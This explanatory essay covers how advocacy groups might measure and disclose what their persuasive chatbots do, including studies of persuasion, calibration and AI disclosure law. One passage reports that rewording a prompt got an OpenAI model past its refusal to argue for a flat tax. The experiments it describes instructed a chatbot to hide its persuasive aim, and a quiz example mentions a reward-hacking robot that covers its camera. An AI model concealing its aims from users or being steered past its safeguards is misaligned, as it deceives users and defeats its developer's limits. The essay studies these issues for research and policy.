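Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, gave 43 people the same five facts about recycling or public transit in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. A day later, chatbot users answered an average of 2.9 out of five questions correctly, game players 2.6 and essay readers 2.1. The groups were too small for these differences to be statistically significant. Still, the game players felt they had learned less than the essay readers did, so an advocacy group can't rely on people's own sense of how much they learned. Quiz scores also had no meaningful relationship with the number of messages or the length of the session.

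A quiz can also test whether a chatbot leaves people misinformed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* studied how using chatbots affected people's knowledge of political issues and found little evidence that it made them less informed.

But people can remember a fact without understanding why it matters, and a group can raise quiz scores by having its chatbot repeat the answers. If the group takes its questions from the chatbot's own replies, the quiz may reward false beliefs. A user who remembered the 69 percent figure that the Fund's chatbot invented for titotal would get a point for it. Outsiders should therefore write the quiz and include facts that count against the group's position.

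Questions about new situations are harder to game. The group could test whether users understood how an AI might acquire unintended goals by describing a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera shows no mess, then asking what might go wrong. Someone who followed the explanation might answer that the robot could cover its camera.

A group can also ask people what changed their minds. *Just the Facts* (2026) did this after conversations in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. People whose belief had fallen overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own views. This is encouraging, but people may not know what moved them, and "it gave me evidence" sounds like a good reason even when the evidence was false. The answers would be more useful if the group also checked whether people could say what the evidence was.

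### Stating the other side's case

Someone who understands a dispute should be able to explain the opposing view in terms its supporters would recognize. In an ideological Turing test, people argue for a position they reject, and judges try to tell them apart from people who hold it.

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people defend either their own side of a political issue or the other side, in writing or in a debate. To win, a participant had to convince at least two of three judges both that they had the better argument and that they weren't pretending.

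Arguing for the other side shifted people's own opinions toward it, and much of the shift remained some weeks later. The test therefore changes what it is supposed to measure. A group that used it would have to record the opinions of both A's users and B's first, then give the test to both. Winners didn't change their opinions more than losers did, so a group shouldn't assume that people who state the opposing case well have come to believe it.

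The test also favors good writers. A chatbot could help its users pass by giving them a polished paragraph to repeat, so the judges should ask a follow-up question. For a chatbot about AI risk, at least some judges should be people who think the danger is small, since the Fund's supporters may not notice when a summary of the skeptical case leaves out its best point.

### Confidence and judgment

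Persuasion can also leave people overconfident. Someone's confidence is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the statements they are 70 percent sure of turn out to be true. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way, but a group can ask users how sure they are of claims it can check, such as claims about what surveys of AI researchers have found.

People could get perfect calibration by answering 50 percent for every statement in a set that is half true and half false, so the score should reward knowledge too. The Brier score does this by squaring the gap between a person's stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a false statement scores 0.81, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50 percent. A chatbot that made its users overconfident would do badly on this measure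 even if it persuaded many of them.

Kestin and Soares asked people how confident they were in their estimates of the risk. The average rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise, 0.8, among people who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares think this reflects greater clarity. It could equally reflect overconfidence after an hour with a skilled advocate, and researchers can't tell which by asking only about confidence.

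Ideally, people would also come away better able to judge arguments for themselves, but that doesn't happen automatically, even when a chatbot argues for the truth. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake over the course of a month, and a chatbot tried to correct their mistakes. Their accuracy improved by 21 percent with its help. But when they judged new items alone right after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start. Their accuracy before each conversation did not change significantly, so the evidence that they got worse at judging news on their own is mixed, but they clearly didn't get better.

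These skills can be taught. Rani and colleagues cite research in which lessons on common fallacies helped people detect fake news. A group could test for the skills by showing users sound and fallacious arguments from both sides of a debate about AI. It should look especially at whether users can spot a bad argument for the group's own conclusion. The arguments need to be new each time, or the chatbot could prepare users for them.

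### After the best opposing case

Suppose the group in the invented example now shows every convert the best opposing case it can find. Afterward, 70 percent of A's converts and 50 percent of B's still hold their new view.

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Converts after the chat | 280 | 340 |
| Share who keep the view | 70% | 50% |
| Converts who remain | 196 | 170 |
| Share of all 1,000 users | 19.6% | 17.0% |

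The ranking reverses, and B would have needed to keep about 58 percent of its converts to match A. One natural explanation is that A's users already knew that experts disagree, so the opposing case surprised them less.

By the formula above, A's new lead of 2.6 points has a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 6.0, so the group can't be sure that A is better, although it can be fairly confident that B's 6-point lead is gone. It would need about 3,500 users per variant to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2.6-point gap. If it paid participants £12 an hour for 20-minute sessions, a study of that size would cost about £28,000.

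The comparison should include everyone who started each version, as the last row does. Comparing only the converts would be misleading, because the two versions may have persuaded different kinds of people. The analysis should handle users who convert but never read the opposing case the same way in both groups.

An advocacy group could cheat by choosing a weak opponent, so someone who holds the opposing view should write the reply. The group could also teach users to dismiss all criticism, for instance by telling them that every skeptic works for an AI company, and those users would then keep their view for a bad reason. To catch this, the group could show users a correction to something the chatbot got wrong. People who understood the argument should accept the correction and still resist a poor objection.

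### When a true view loses

A serious objection to this test is that a skilled opponent can talk people out of the truth. If a chatbot as persuasive as the one that promoted conspiracy theories wrote the opposing case, many people might abandon a true belief they held for good reasons.

The number of people who keep a view therefore doesn't measure whether the view is true. If all but 5 of A's converts gave it up, that might reflect the persuasiveness of the reply's writer more than the facts about AI. But the test can still compare A with B when both sets of users read the same reply, because any skill or trickery in it is the same for both. The comparison fails only if the reply is so effective that nearly everyone in both sets gives up the view, or so weak that nearly everyone keeps it.

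The group can also make the contest fairer. Fact-checkers could remove false claims from the reply, and the original chatbot could have one chance to answer it. The group could then ask users for their final opinion a few days later, when the most recent message has less of an advantage. It should record how much users' confidence changes as well as whether they give up their view. A user who goes from 90 percent sure to 70 percent after hearing a good objection may be reasoning better than one whose confidence doesn't change.

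Some people will hold a true view on trust, with little understanding of the argument for it, and a clever reply will easily change their minds. They would have been right to keep the view. But a group that says it persuades people by explaining should count them as people to whom it hasn't yet explained the argument.

### Asking people about the method

A group could also turn Breakey's sunlight test into a survey. It would tell users how it chose its argument, and users of B would learn why the sentence about experts was missing. It would then ask users whether they still hold the view and whether they think this was a fair way to persuade them.

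*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes close to measuring whether users approve of a chatbot's methods. In an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, some participants saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. Seeing the instructions reduced the chatbot's effect, but the experiment measured persuasion, not approval. A user might be less persuaded and have no complaint about the method, or be fully persuaded and feel used.

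People may also approve of a method because they like the conclusion it led them to. The group could check this by asking a random half of its users about the same method used by an organization that argues the opposite. If users accept the method from the group but not from its opponents, their approval depends on which side uses it. The question's wording also matters, because hardly anyone would object to a description as vague as "we use feedback to improve our explanations."

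Any of these measures will become less reliable once a group uses it to select variants, as the conversion rate did. The group should therefore keep at least one measure that it doesn't use for selection. For example, it could choose variants by how many converts keep their new view after hearing the opposing case, and have outsiders give a new quiz every few months. If the number of lasting converts keeps rising while quiz scores stay flat, the chatbot is probably getting better at making people hold on to a view, but not at explaining it.

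## What cause chatbots must disclose, and what disclosure changes

Users can object to a group's methods only if they know about them. European law requires the group behind a cause chatbot to tell users that they are talking to an AI, which most of them will have guessed. California law requires this only in narrow circumstances. Neither generally requires the group to disclose that the chatbot is trying to change users' minds, although an experiment from July 2026 suggests that people respond much more strongly to learning that than to learning that they are talking to an AI.

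The table gives the four rules that matter most as of December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What users must learn | Does it cover a nonprofit's chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems that talk with people in the EU | That they are talking to an AI | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone who offers or uses an AI system in the EU | Nothing specific | Yes, but it bans only seriously harmful manipulation |
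| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Sponsors and publishers of political advertising | That it is a political ad, who sponsored it and what it is meant to influence | Mostly not, though it can cover paid ads for the chatbot |
| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive Californians about a sale or a vote | That it is a bot | Rarely |

### The duty to identify an AI

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, even for free. A group that builds a chatbot on a rented language model and puts it on its own site is therefore most likely a provider.

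An American group has the same duty if it offers its chatbot in the EU or if people there use its output, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. It is somewhat unclear whether an English-language site that anyone can open meets this test, but a group that buys advertisements in Germany would struggle to show that its German users were unforeseeable.

The disclosure must be in plain view by the start of a user's first conversation. A line in the terms of use doesn't count, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning that the site uses language models. The chatbot must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where users may be vulnerable or in distress, which could include people talking to a chatbot about human extinction.

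No notice is required when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, and says providers can't rely on it if children, elderly people or others who might be confused can use the system. A cause chatbot on a public website therefore needs a notice.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing correspondence, must also disclose whom they are acting for. This could affect systems like PETA's AutoRabbit, which writes to supporters by email and text message. A group can't avoid Article 50 by calling its chatbot an experiment, because the Act's research exemption covers systems that exist only for scientific research, not ones that also serve another purpose, such as persuading people.

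Article 50 separately covers AI-generated text that an organization publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. A reply that only one user can see doesn't count as published. But if a group turned its chatbot's best replies into articles, it would have to label them as AI-generated unless a knowledgeable person had checked their substance and someone took editorial responsibility.

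### Banned manipulation and lawful persuasion

Article 5 of the AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. A group therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that software had picked the winning argument.

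The technique must also be reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't cover most advocacy. Variant B is unlikely to violate it, since few people suffer serious harm from missing one sentence about expert disagreement. A chatbot that frightened someone into giving away their savings might violate it.

The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning." A group that openly states its chatbot's purpose is therefore in a safer legal position. This gives groups some reason to disclose their intent but no general duty to do so, because hiding a chatbot's aim breaks Article 5 only if the other conditions are also met.

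### Political advertising

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires more disclosure than Article 50 does. It covers messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law, whoever is behind them. Anyone who publishes such a message for pay must label it as a political advertisement and name the sponsor. They must also identify the election or law it concerns, say whether the sponsor used targeting, and provide a notice with details such as the amount spent.

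These labeling rules don't apply when an organization prepares and spreads a message itself. The European Partnership for Democracy's *TTPA Cheatsheet* (2026), a guide for civil society groups, says that a group's own online posts count as political advertising only if it pays to promote them. For the same reason, the rules normally wouldn't cover a chatbot on the group's own website.

Paid ads that send people to the chatbot could be covered, depending on their content. In its *Draft guidance on political advertising* (2025), the Commission limited the rules on influencing legislation to laws that are in progress or clearly expected. An ad urging people to support a pending amendment would probably be covered, but one that only gave the Fund's explanation that AI systems consist of trillions of numbers nobody designed probably wouldn't be.

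The rules are less clear when a chatbot tailors its arguments. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr say in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. But its definition covers messages spread "by any means," and its rules on targeting apply even to an organization's own online messages. If a chatbot argued for a pending EU law and chose its arguments by the visitor's age and profession, a regulator could plausibly call that targeting. The group would then have to explain the main logic behind those choices.

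### California's narrower rule

California's Business and Professions Code section 17941 makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the person using it also intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to promote a commercial sale or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing that it is a bot removes the liability.

The law can apply to nonprofits because it defines a person to include associations and other legal entities, according to a California Assembly analysis. But a chatbot that asks people to worry about AI or sign a petition isn't selling anything or telling them how to vote. The law would cover such a chatbot if it posed as a human and deceived Californians about a ballot measure.

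AB 410 would have broadened the law by adding a provision for anyone whose bot communicates with people autonomously, whether or not a sale or a vote is involved (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California AB 410*, 2025). The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

### Professional codes and AI companies' policies

Professional codes for fundraisers and public relations workers set a higher standard of openness than these laws do, though many bind only members. The Public Relations Society of America tells its members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent. Under the Donor Bill of Rights, which American fundraising associations drew up, donors are entitled to know whether the person asking for money is a volunteer, an employee or a hired solicitor. A chatbot is none of these, but the rule is meant to let donors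 know who is asking, and a group can easily tell them.

Under Britain's Code of Fundraising Practice, fundraisers must not mislead people, including by leaving out information. If the group used variant B to ask for a donation, it would have to argue that omitting the sentence about experts was unlikely to mislead anyone.

Groups that rent a model must also follow its developer's usage policy, which can be stricter than the law. In October 2025, OpenAI's policy prohibited using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic had loosened a similar ban the month before but still prohibited deceptive political uses and voter targeting. Anthropic also required public-facing chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Companies revise these policies often, so a group should check the current version before launching a chatbot that presses for new laws.

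Models enforce such limits unevenly. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an OpenAI model before their experiment, it refused five times out of ten to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals." After they changed the wording to say that some of these people "may pay more tax," it argued for the policy every time. A group can't assume its campaign complies with a company's policy just because the model agrees to argue for it.

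### What people did when they knew the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to one of three conditions. Each person discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Its instructions, the most effective from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, told it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was doing so. The chatbot worked the same way in every condition and had no information about which notice the person had seen.

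The control group saw no notice. A second group saw a card saying that they were about to talk to an AI. The card stayed up for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message during the chat. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and hide that aim, named the position it would argue for, and quoted part of the instructions.

| Notice | Participants | Average shift toward the policy (points out of 100) |
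|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI identity | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI identity, aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The identity label had no detectable effect. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 2 points in either direction. Disclosing intent reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

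The label may have failed because it gave people no new information. Even without it, 98 percent knew that they had talked to an AI, and 30 percent of the control group falsely remembered seeing a label.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because labels also fail when they give people new information. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Only 31 percent of the unlabeled group thought an AI had written the message, while nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed the label.

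The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.1 points, 95 percent interval −1.7 to 2.0). It also made almost no difference to how accurate people thought the message was. However, Gallegos and colleagues found that older people were less persuaded by a message with an AI label than by one with a human label. The word "expert" may also have made the AI label sound like a recommendation. Still, people seem to judge a factual argument mostly by what it says, whether or not an AI wrote it.

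Identity disclosure is still worth having because people have a right to know whether they are confiding in a person or a machine, even if knowing doesn't change their minds about policy. But a group that relies on disclosure to protect people from undue influence has little evidence that it works.

### A harsher view of the campaign

Intent disclosure also made people think worse of the chatbot and the campaign behind it, which the AI label alone did not do. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who knew the aim and instructions rated the approach less acceptable (about 4.5 versus 4.8 on a seven-point scale). They also agreed more with criticisms, such as that organizations using this approach are untrustworthy, and felt about 5 points colder toward the chatbot on a 100-point scale.

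People's views remained fairly mild despite these changes. The average acceptability rating was still above the middle of the scale. People in the third group had just read that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim, but when asked whether it had tried to manipulate them, they averaged about 3.2 out of 7, which is on the side of disagreement.

The study doesn't show which part of the notice was responsible. Learning that a chatbot was told to conceal its goal may well do more damage than learning that it has one. An honest group wouldn't give its chatbot that instruction, so it would have no concealment to disclose and might lose less influence and goodwill than the campaign in the experiment did.

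A group whose position is already obvious might also lose less by disclosing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research suggesting that disclosure adds little when people can already see that someone is trying to persuade them. Visitors to the Fund's site know which side it is on, though they may not know how it chooses its arguments.

Other limits make the size of the effect uncertain. The researchers used one model and one set of instructions, and chose issues on which chatbots had already proved especially persuasive. People may also get used to such notices and stop reading them. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, while real users can close the page when they see the notice. On the other hand, only 79 percent of the third group remembered the disclosure afterward, and the researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people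 who noticed it.

### Was the missing half manipulation?

About half of the chatbot's effect vanished when people learned what it was doing. That is some reason, though not a conclusive one, to call that half manipulation. If manipulation is hidden influence, then influence that disappears on disclosure may well be manipulation. The chatbot in the experiment was hiding something, and a method passes Breakey's sunlight test only if it would still work when people knew about it.

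But people can have good reasons to be less persuaded by an advocate, even when every argument is sound. Suppose a user thinks that a policy is as likely to work as not, and then hears about a striking study in its favor. These figures are invented:

- An impartial expert would mention such a study 60 percent of the time if the policy works and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. Hearing about it from the expert should raise the user's estimate from 50 to 75 percent.
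- An advocate searches harder for favorable studies, and would mention one 90 percent of the time if the policy works and 60 percent if it doesn't. Hearing about it from the advocate should raise the estimate only to 60 percent.

A user who learns that the supposed expert is an advocate should therefore cut the shift from 25 points to 10. The study is still real, but it is weaker evidence because the advocate was looking for it. If the advocate had posed as impartial, the pose produced the other 15 points, and a critic could fairly call that part manipulation.

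Some people will cut more than 15 points, however. A user who drops back to 50 percent has rejected a good reason because of who offered it. The loss beyond 15 points shows that disclosure can make people worse at using evidence, not that the argument had manipulated them.

The results don't show how much of the missing half each explanation accounts for. About 16 percent of people who knew the aim explicitly disagreed at least once during the chat, compared with 7 percent of the control group. This might reflect careful scrutiny or a determination not to give in. They weren't significantly angrier, which is some evidence against the idea that they were simply rebelling against being told what to think. Some may also have reported a smaller change because they didn't want to look gullible.

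Outright falsehoods probably explain little of the loss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the fact-checking method that Hackenburg's team developed and found that about 96 percent of the chatbot's claims were accurate.

Likewise, the half of the persuasive effect that remained after disclosure isn't necessarily rational persuasion. A guilt trip can work on people who recognize it, and people who know a chatbot's aim can still miss what it leaves out.

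### An experiment that could tell

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the quality of the arguments as well as the disclosure. They would prepare two sets of arguments that persuade equally well when people don't know the chatbot's aim. One set would contain arguments that people on both sides of the issue judge to be sound. The other would contain misleading arguments, such as ones that leave out an important objection. For each set, the researchers would tell half of the participants the chatbot's aim before showing them the arguments.

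If disclosure helps people spot tricks, it should weaken the misleading arguments more than the sound ones. If it makes people distrust everything the chatbot says, it should weaken both about equally. The table shows invented results for each possibility, in points of opinion change.

| | Sound arguments, aim hidden | Sound arguments, aim disclosed | Misleading arguments, aim hidden | Misleading arguments, aim disclosed |
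|---|---|---|---|---|
| People spot the tricks | 12 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| People distrust everything | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

In both cases disclosure cuts the average effect from 12 points to 6, so researchers couldn't distinguish the two cases without varying the arguments. Judging by the precision of the 2026 study, they would need about 1,300 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting the first pattern. If disclosure weakened misleading arguments by only 3 points more than sound ones, they would need about 5,300.

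Another group could read the best case for each side and then give their opinions as a baseline. If disclosure moved people who saw sound arguments further from that baseline, they were probably discounting the arguments too much. The researchers should also vary what the notice discloses, so that some people learn only the chatbot's aim and others also read its instructions, with or without an order to conceal that aim.

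### Why groups have little reason to disclose

Until someone runs such an experiment, a group knows only that it may lose influence and goodwill by disclosing fully. A competitor that hides its aim avoids both losses, at least until someone finds out.

The testing loop makes this worse. If 20 percent of people would convert anyway, a notice that halved variant A's effect would lower its conversion rate from 28 to 24 percent. In a test with 1,000 users per version, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4 percent of the time. The group would conclude that the notice reduces conversions and remove it, just as it removed the sentence about expert disagreement.

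A group that takes disclosure seriously therefore has to keep the notice out of its persuasion tests. It can test different wordings of the notice, but it should choose the one people understand best.

A group that discloses its chatbot's intent would still compete with others that disclose nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue for making intent disclosure binding and open to audit, partly because a group could otherwise describe its chatbot's purpose misleadingly. A common rule would reduce every campaign's influence somewhat but wouldn't favor those willing to hide more. Organizations with the same cause could agree on such a rule without waiting for a law, though it wouldn't bind their opponents.

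Chatbots may also remain persuasive enough to be useful after disclosure. Although its aim was clear, the chatbot in the experiment still moved opinions by 6.3 points, close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues. But if a group can persuade people only by hiding what it is doing, its dependence on concealment is a more serious problem than the disclosure notice.

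### What each disclosure tells the user

| Disclosure | What it helps the user understand | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| AI identity | No person is reading or caring about the reply | Who is behind it and what they want |
| Sponsor | Whose interests and record to consider | What this chatbot is supposed to achieve |
| Persuasive aim | The chatbot is arguing for one side | What it may leave out |
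| Instructions | How it is supposed to argue, and whether it has orders to omit or conceal anything | Why the group chose those instructions |
| Selection by testing | The arguments are the ones that changed the most minds | Whether they are also the soundest |

The sponsor's name is most useful when someone else runs the chatbot. Samin has shared the Fund's prompt with a few allied organizations, and people who use their versions may not know where the arguments came from. A name means little to someone who has never heard of the group, so the notice should also include the group's goal, such as "We campaign for a treaty to limit AI."

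Disclosing that the chatbot aims to persuade probably matters most to the typical user. This disclosure takes one sentence and gives people a reason to ask what the other side would say.

Full instructions are more useful to critics than to ordinary visitors. Even a group that keeps its prompts private, as the Fund does, can give users a short summary that mentions anything a reasonable person would object to.

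Neither experiment tested what happens when people learn that a group chose its arguments by testing which ones persuade. This information might matter, because people tend to assume that an advocate leads with the strongest reasons, while the group's chatbot leads with whatever persuaded earlier users. If the group also screens its arguments for soundness, it should say so, because that affects how much users should discount them.

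### A sample notice

An AI safety group could put this above the first message:

> You are talking to an AI, not a person. We are [name], and we built it to persuade you that AI could end humanity and that governments should limit it. It argues for our side and sometimes gets facts wrong. Many experts disagree with us. You can ask the chatbot about their views or read their case here. We test our arguments and keep the ones that change the most minds. You can also read the chatbot's rules here.

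Most people could read this in under half a minute. The first sentence gives the information Article 50 requires, and the rest goes beyond it. A shorter line, such as "AI chatbot arguing for [name]," could stay on the screen during the conversation. The group has to ask separately for consent to keep transcripts or experiment on users.

The sentence about experts puts the caveat missing from B in the disclosure, where A/B testing can't remove it. Other causes would need a different sentence, stating the fact their critics would most want users to hear. A group that tests nothing should leave out the line about testing, and one that has outsiders check its arguments could say so.

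The group can find out whether the notice works by asking some users, after the chat, who built the chatbot and what it was trying to do. It should keep rewording the notice until most users answer correctly, even if fewer of them convert.
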